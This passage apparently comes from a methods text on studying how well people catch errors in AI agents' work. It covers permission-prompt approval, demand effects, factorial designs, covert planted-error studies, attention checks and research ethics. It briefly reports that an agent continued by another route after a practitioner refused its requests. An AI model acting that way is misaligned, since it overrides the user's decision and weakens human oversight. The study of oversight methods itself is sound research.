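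Approval figures come from many more people but reveal less about what those people did. Careless clicking may contribute to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Of 16 agent users questioned before a study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 reports the actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts told users too little about what would happen. But approval does not prove that nobody checked, because a user may have read the command and found it safe, or may intend to inspect the result and undo it if necessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study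 of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. Refusals are also hard to interpret. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

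## Study designs that measure or reduce the effect

Researchers can reduce, or at least measure, the effects of instructions, payment and test framing, but the best study design depends on what they want to know. A company estimating how many of an agent's mistakes its customers will catch needs an accurate detection rate, while a designer choosing between two traces needs only the difference between their detection rates.

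### When a difference between interfaces survives

A study that makes everyone check more may still show which of two interfaces is better, depending on how the better one helps. In the hypothetical cases below, everyone opens the trace in the laboratory, but only some people do in ordinary use. The detection rate is the share of people who open the trace multiplied by the share of those who then notice the error.

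| Effect of the new trace | Ordinary use, old trace | Ordinary use, new trace | Laboratory, old trace | Laboratory, new trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% × 80% = 40% | 60% | 80% |
| More people open it | 20% × 90% = 18% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 90% | 90% |
| Easier to read, but fewer people open it | 40% × 50% = 20% | 20% × 80% = 16% | 50% | 80% |

If the new trace is only easier to read, the laboratory study identifies the better trace but shows a gap of 20 points instead of 10. The study misses the benefit entirely if the new trace works by getting more people to look, because everyone in the laboratory is already looking.

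The study is most misleading when the new trace helps those who read it but makes other people less likely to open it, perhaps because its neat opening summary seems to settle the matter. That trace is 30 points better in the laboratory but four points worse at home, so a designer who trusted the laboratory result would choose the worse trace.

Researchers can look for this problem by recording which participants open the trace as well as which ones find the error. This record is useless if everyone opens the trace, so the study also needs a setting in which some participants choose not to.

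### Pushing participants in both directions

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a way to estimate how much participants' wish to please researchers could have changed a result. The researchers openly ask some participants to do more of something and others to do less. If people with no wish to please would behave somewhere in between, the two groups' results are upper and lower limits on that behavior.

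De Quidt and colleagues tested the method online with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. In the weak version, they told participants they were expected to do more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong version, they told participants that doing more, or less, would "do us a favor." The average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations in the weak version and about 0.6 in the strong one. Across individual tasks, the gap in the strong version ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

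The researchers argue that even the weak request is a clearer signal than participants get in most experiments, so they think demand effects are usually modest. Oversight studies may be an exception, because many of them openly ask participants to judge whether the agent is right. One of the 11 tasks resembles checking because it takes effort but little skill. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and the strong request affected those who were not paid for their score about 3.5 times as much as those who were. People who read a trace for a flat fee might respond to requests in a similar way.

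Suppose researchers use this method to compare how many people open the trace with interfaces A and B. With A, 85% open it when asked to check more than usual, and 40% when asked to check less. With B, the figures are 90% and 55%. The limits on B's advantage are

lowest: 55 − 85 = −30 points

highest: 90 − 40 = +50 points

Interface B could therefore be much better than interface A or much worse. The range is wide because it allows for participants who try to please the researchers by checking more with one interface and less with the other. The method can still give a clear answer when the true effect is large. In the key-pressing task, pay increased effort by 0.23 to 1.21 standard deviations, even with the strong requests.

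Researchers can get a narrower estimate by comparing people who received the same request. B is ahead by five points among people asked to check more and by 15 among people asked to check less. The average, 10 points, is a reasonable estimate if the requests make it completely clear to participants what the researchers want, and if asking for more checking raises it about as much as asking for less lowers it. These are strong assumptions, and the gap among people asked to check more may be small only because nearly all of them are already checking.

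The limits are wrong if natural behavior lies outside them. This could happen if many participants did the opposite of what the researchers asked, but that seems to be rare. When de Quidt and colleagues gave people a task twice, adding a strong request the second time, about 65% complied, 30% did not change their behavior and 5% did the opposite.

The request might also change what people would naturally do, which is a more serious problem for oversight studies. Someone who would never have thought of opening the trace might do so after reading "check less than you normally would", because the sentence reminds her that checking is possible. The lower limit would then be too high. The programmers who did not protect passwords until someone mentioned security show that this risk is real.

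Even correct limits apply only to behavior in the study. The method accounts for participants' wish to please the researcher, but not for the low stakes, the quiet room or the absence of other work. The lower limit could be 40% in the laboratory even if only 15% of people open the trace at home.

### Varying the instruction, error rate and pay separately

Bounding gives researchers an idea of how much participants' wish to please could matter, but it does not separate the effects of the instruction, the error rate and the pay. A factorial experiment can separate them by testing every combination. With two instructions, two error rates and two payment schemes, there would be eight groups.

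In a study of agent oversight, each participant could receive 20 finished tasks, each with a final answer and a trace. The researchers would ask half the participants to use the answers to make decisions, such as whether to buy the museum pass, and the other half to judge whether each answer is correct. Everyone would have the same two buttons, one to accept the answer and one to send it back with a reason. If the buttons differed between the groups, the researchers could not tell whether the instructions or the buttons had changed people's behavior.

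Half of the participants would see one wrong answer among the 20 answers, and the other half would see ten. The eighteenth answer would be the same wrong one for everybody, and the answer just before it would always be correct, in case a recent error makes people more alert. Both versions would also share ten correct answers. Researchers would compare detections on the shared wrong answer and false alarms on the shared correct ones, so that they don't mistake a harder error for a less careful participant. Nobody would receive feedback during the session. All participants would earn a flat fee, and half would also earn a bonus for each right decision.

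| Comparison | What researchers would learn |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness or using the answer, with the same error rate and pay | The effect of the instruction |
| Ten wrong answers or one, with the same instruction and pay | The effect of meeting more errors |
| A bonus for accuracy or a flat fee, with the same instruction and error rate | The effect of pay |
| The effect of pay under each instruction | Whether pay matters less when the instruction has already made people check |
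| The effect of pay at each error rate | Whether pay works mainly when errors are common, as the payoff formula predicts |

Researchers would need to measure four outcomes in every group: whether people open the trace, whether they send back the wrong answer for the right reason, how many correct answers they send back, and how long they take. They could use detections and false alarms together to tell whether the instruction has made people more sensitive to errors or only lowered their criterion for sending answers back. If people open more traces and take longer but catch no more errors, the instruction has only increased their effort.

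The comparison of error rates measures only the effect of the errors people notice. To measure the effect of believing that errors are common, the researchers could truthfully tell some participants the error rate.

If 40% of people catch the shared error under one instruction and 55% under the other, the experiment would need about 340 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same participants would be enough to detect equally large effects of the error rate and pay, because every participant counts in all three comparisons. But detecting a 15-point difference in the effect of pay between the two instructions would take about four times as many people.

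### One late error in a long session

Even one wrong answer in 20 may be more than many users see. Researchers can more closely imitate the experience of using a reliable agent by running a long session with a single failure near the end. Molloy and Parasuraman tried this with automated systems in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). In a 30-minute session, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true for a simple monitoring task and for a complex one done alongside other tasks. People who did only the complex task noticed the failure equally well in both periods.

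A study that places its only error in the first few minutes may therefore overstate how well people would catch errors later, particularly if they have other work to do. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the monitoring over three sessions, in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching its displays for a single automation failure.

The main drawback of giving each participant a single error is that each person provides only one observation of detection. Once participants catch the error or learn that they missed it, they no longer expect the agent to be right every time. With 12 participants, the number in each of the Magentic-UI studies, a detection rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, compared with about seven points for 200 participants. Researchers also learn about only one error unless they give different errors to different people,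 which requires an even larger sample. False alarms are much easier to measure in these sessions because nearly every output is correct.

### Cover stories and suspicion

Researchers can also give participants a false or incomplete account of the study's purpose. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, told 14 university employees that she wanted to learn how people use technology at work. She placed a webcam in each person's office, asked them to work as usual and left. After 55 minutes they received a fake email with a link, apparently from their supervisor or a senior researcher. Four clicked the link, and seven reported the email to the IT department.

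Distler then explained the deception and asked participants whether they had suspected it. Nobody said they had, but such answers are not entirely reliable. Participants who fell for the email might claim they were suspicious to avoid looking foolish, and any who guessed the purpose might deny it to avoid spoiling the research. It is better to ask participants what they think the study is about before revealing its purpose.

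Excluding everyone who was suspicious of the study can also bias the results. Participants who find a planted error have good reason to suspect that researchers planted it, so the exclusion may remove many of the people who caught the error and make the measured detection rate too low. Researchers should report the result both with and without the suspicious participants.

A cover story also has to be right in small details. Distler's first three participants received the email in English and recognised the trick immediately, because they expected the sender to use another language. An error planted in an agent's work would have to match the agent's usual style. Deception also harms later studies, because participants who expect researchers to lie will try to guess the real purpose. De Quidt and colleagues note that their method would then fail, because it relies on people believing the requests.

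Distler's participants may also have been unusual. Only 14 of the about 70 employees invited took part, despite a payment of €60 in vouchers. People who are comfortable working in front of a webcam may be more confident about their work than their colleagues, and all the participants knew that someone was watching. The design did let Distler ask them what they had been thinking. Those who clicked described a quick, almost automatic reaction, while those who did not had noticed something odd, such as the writing style or the request itself.

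### Covert studies in real work

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied employees of a large company who knew that it sometimes ran phishing tests but not that this study was taking place. Over 15 months, the company sent 14,733 of its employees eight simulated phishing emails each, at random times among their ordinary mail. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32% of the employees clicked on at least one.

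The company randomly assigned employees to different kinds of help, so the study could also compare them. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning above each simulated email. The half of employees who were sent to a training page when they fell for a test clicked more often over the whole study than the other half (3,593 times compared with 3,087), the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve. A company could test two agent interfaces in the same way to learn which one helps people during ordinary work.

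The low click rate could reflect unread emails as well as detection, because the company did not record whether employees opened them. Employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails as suspicious, so the share they recognised as fake could be anywhere from about 9% to about 94%. A covert study of agents would have a similar problem if it only recorded whether people used a wrong answer, since they might ignore an answer they no longer needed. The researchers would also need to record whether people opened, corrected or complained about the answer.

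Employees received only eight test emails in 15 months, so the tests barely changed how much phishing they expected. Airport security services use the same principle when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and Evans and colleagues used it when they slipped old mammograms into a clinic's normal work. An agent's developer could also plant an occasional error, but would need thousands of users or a long time to collect enough observations.

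Instead of planting errors, researchers can have experts recheck a random sample of the agent's real outputs and then look up what users did with them. This is safer, but it is expensive when errors are rare. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the experts must recheck 1,000 outputs to find about 20 errors, and they might miss some.

### Should researchers exclude careless participants?

Many online studies include attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues tested whether excluding such people changes the results of phishing research in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021). They recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk and 300 from Prolific, a similar marketplace for research participants. They told everyone that some of the emails were phishing, then had each person judge 14 emails, half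 of which were phishing.

The researchers used an easy check and a hard one. The easy check was a line in a list of questions that told people to select "Never". The hard check was a long question about training that ended with an instruction to ignore the question and choose the third answer. The researchers classed people as dishonest if they finished in under three minutes or gave a meaningless written answer.

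| Group | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 122 (41%) | 13 (4%) |
| Honest, but failed the hard check | 34 (11%) | 122 (41%) |
| Honest and passed both checks | 143 (48%) | 164 (55%) |

There is a good case for excluding the dishonest group, because many of them on Mechanical Turk called every email phishing, which gave them a high detection rate and many false alarms. But excluding the honest people who failed the hard check would change the results, and by a different amount on each platform. On Mechanical Turk, their accuracy differed significantly from that of the most attentive group for both phishing and genuine emails, while on Prolific it differed significantly only for genuine emails.

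Excluding people who fail a hard attention check could badly distort a study of agent oversight, because people who skim a question may also skim a trace. In a hypothetical study of 100 people, the 60 who pass the check catch 50% of errors, and the 40 who fail it catch 20%. The detection rate is 38% for everyone but 50% after exclusions. The higher figure leaves out people who skim, as many users do.

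Attention checks may also strengthen demand effects. Matsuura and colleagues warn that noticing several checks may make people more attentive than usual. A participant who has just found a hidden instruction has good reason to look for traps in the agent's work. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, de Quidt and colleagues found that people who passed a similar check responded more strongly to the researchers' requests than those who failed it. Excluding people who fail could therefore leave a sample that is unusually eager to follow hints.

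A sensible compromise would be to exclude people who clearly did not do the task, keep those who did it carelessly, and put any attention check after the last agent output. Researchers should also report results for all participants, including those excluded, because careless and dishonest participants are sometimes hard to tell apart.

### Consent, debriefing and harm

The most realistic studies are the hardest to justify ethically, because participants may behave differently if they know exactly what they have agreed to. Distler got approval from her university's ethics board and participants' consent to be observed. After explaining the deception, she asked everyone for consent again and allowed them to withdraw. She also got permission from the professors whose names she used in the emails and kept participants' behavior confidential.

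Lain and colleagues did not obtain informed consent or debrief participants. The company's head of information security approved the study. The researchers received only anonymised data, which their university's rules allowed them to analyse without ethics approval. They argue that the risk was minimal because employees receive real phishing emails anyway, but acknowledge that such tests can waste people's time and create distrust. The company had to cancel one planned test, a simulated fraud message in the chief executive's name, because it caused confusion.

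Planting errors in an agent's work can do more harm than sending a fake phishing email. A researcher controls where the fake link leads, so clicking on it does no damage. But a user who receives a planted wrong estimate for her own museum visit may waste $20, and a planted fault in a billing program could overcharge thousands of customers. The developer would have to stop the error before it took effect, for example by letting the user approve the faulty program and then installing the correct version. This would be difficult if the user had already copied a wrong figure into an email or otherwise acted on it. Researchers should avoid planting errors in medical, legal or financial work unless they can reliably stop those errors from taking effect.

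Debriefing can also be unpleasant. Distler's participants who clicked on the phishing link felt ashamed and angry with themselves, and none told a colleague. Distler tried to ease these feelings by explaining that even experts find phishing hard to recognise. An employee who misses a planted error may worry that her manager will find out, so researchers should give the employer only group results.

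People may also draw the wrong lesson from a test. In the study by Lain and colleagues, 43% of the surveyed employees who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Distler describes a concern that employees who know about phishing tests may not report a suspicious email because they assume the IT department sent it. If users knew that a developer sometimes planted errors, they might dismiss a real failure as another test.

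As a compromise, the developer can ask users in advance for permission to plant a few harmless errors over the next year, without saying when. Users would know this could happen but would probably stop thinking about it after a few weeks. Those who agreed might be more careful or more trusting than those who refused, so the result might not apply to every user. For most purposes, getting consent is worth this limitation.

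### What a paper should report

Some studies of agent oversight leave out pay, false alarms or other details that readers need to judge whether a detection rate would apply elsewhere. Most of these details would take only a few lines:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, questions and buttons | "Is this result correct?" already suggests checking |
| What participants knew about the purpose, the errors and any scoring | Each could change how hard they look |
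| The share and order of wrong outputs, and whether researchers planted them | People may respond to how many errors they meet and how recently |
| The payment rule, the amounts and any feedback | A bonus or a score can change both effort and suspicion |
| What participants could lose by missing an error or rejecting correct work | Laboratory mistakes often cost less than real ones |
| How many people opened the trace, and how long they spent | A low detection rate can come from not looking or from not understanding |
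| Detections and false alarms as counts, for each kind of error | An average can hide an error that almost nobody catches |
| Answers to suspicion questions, and results before and after exclusions | Exclusions can remove the most careful or the most careless people |

The researchers should also say whether they are estimating how many errors people catch in ordinary use or only comparing interfaces. If they publish the traces and the planted errors, another team can show the same material to people who only have to decide whether to buy the pass.
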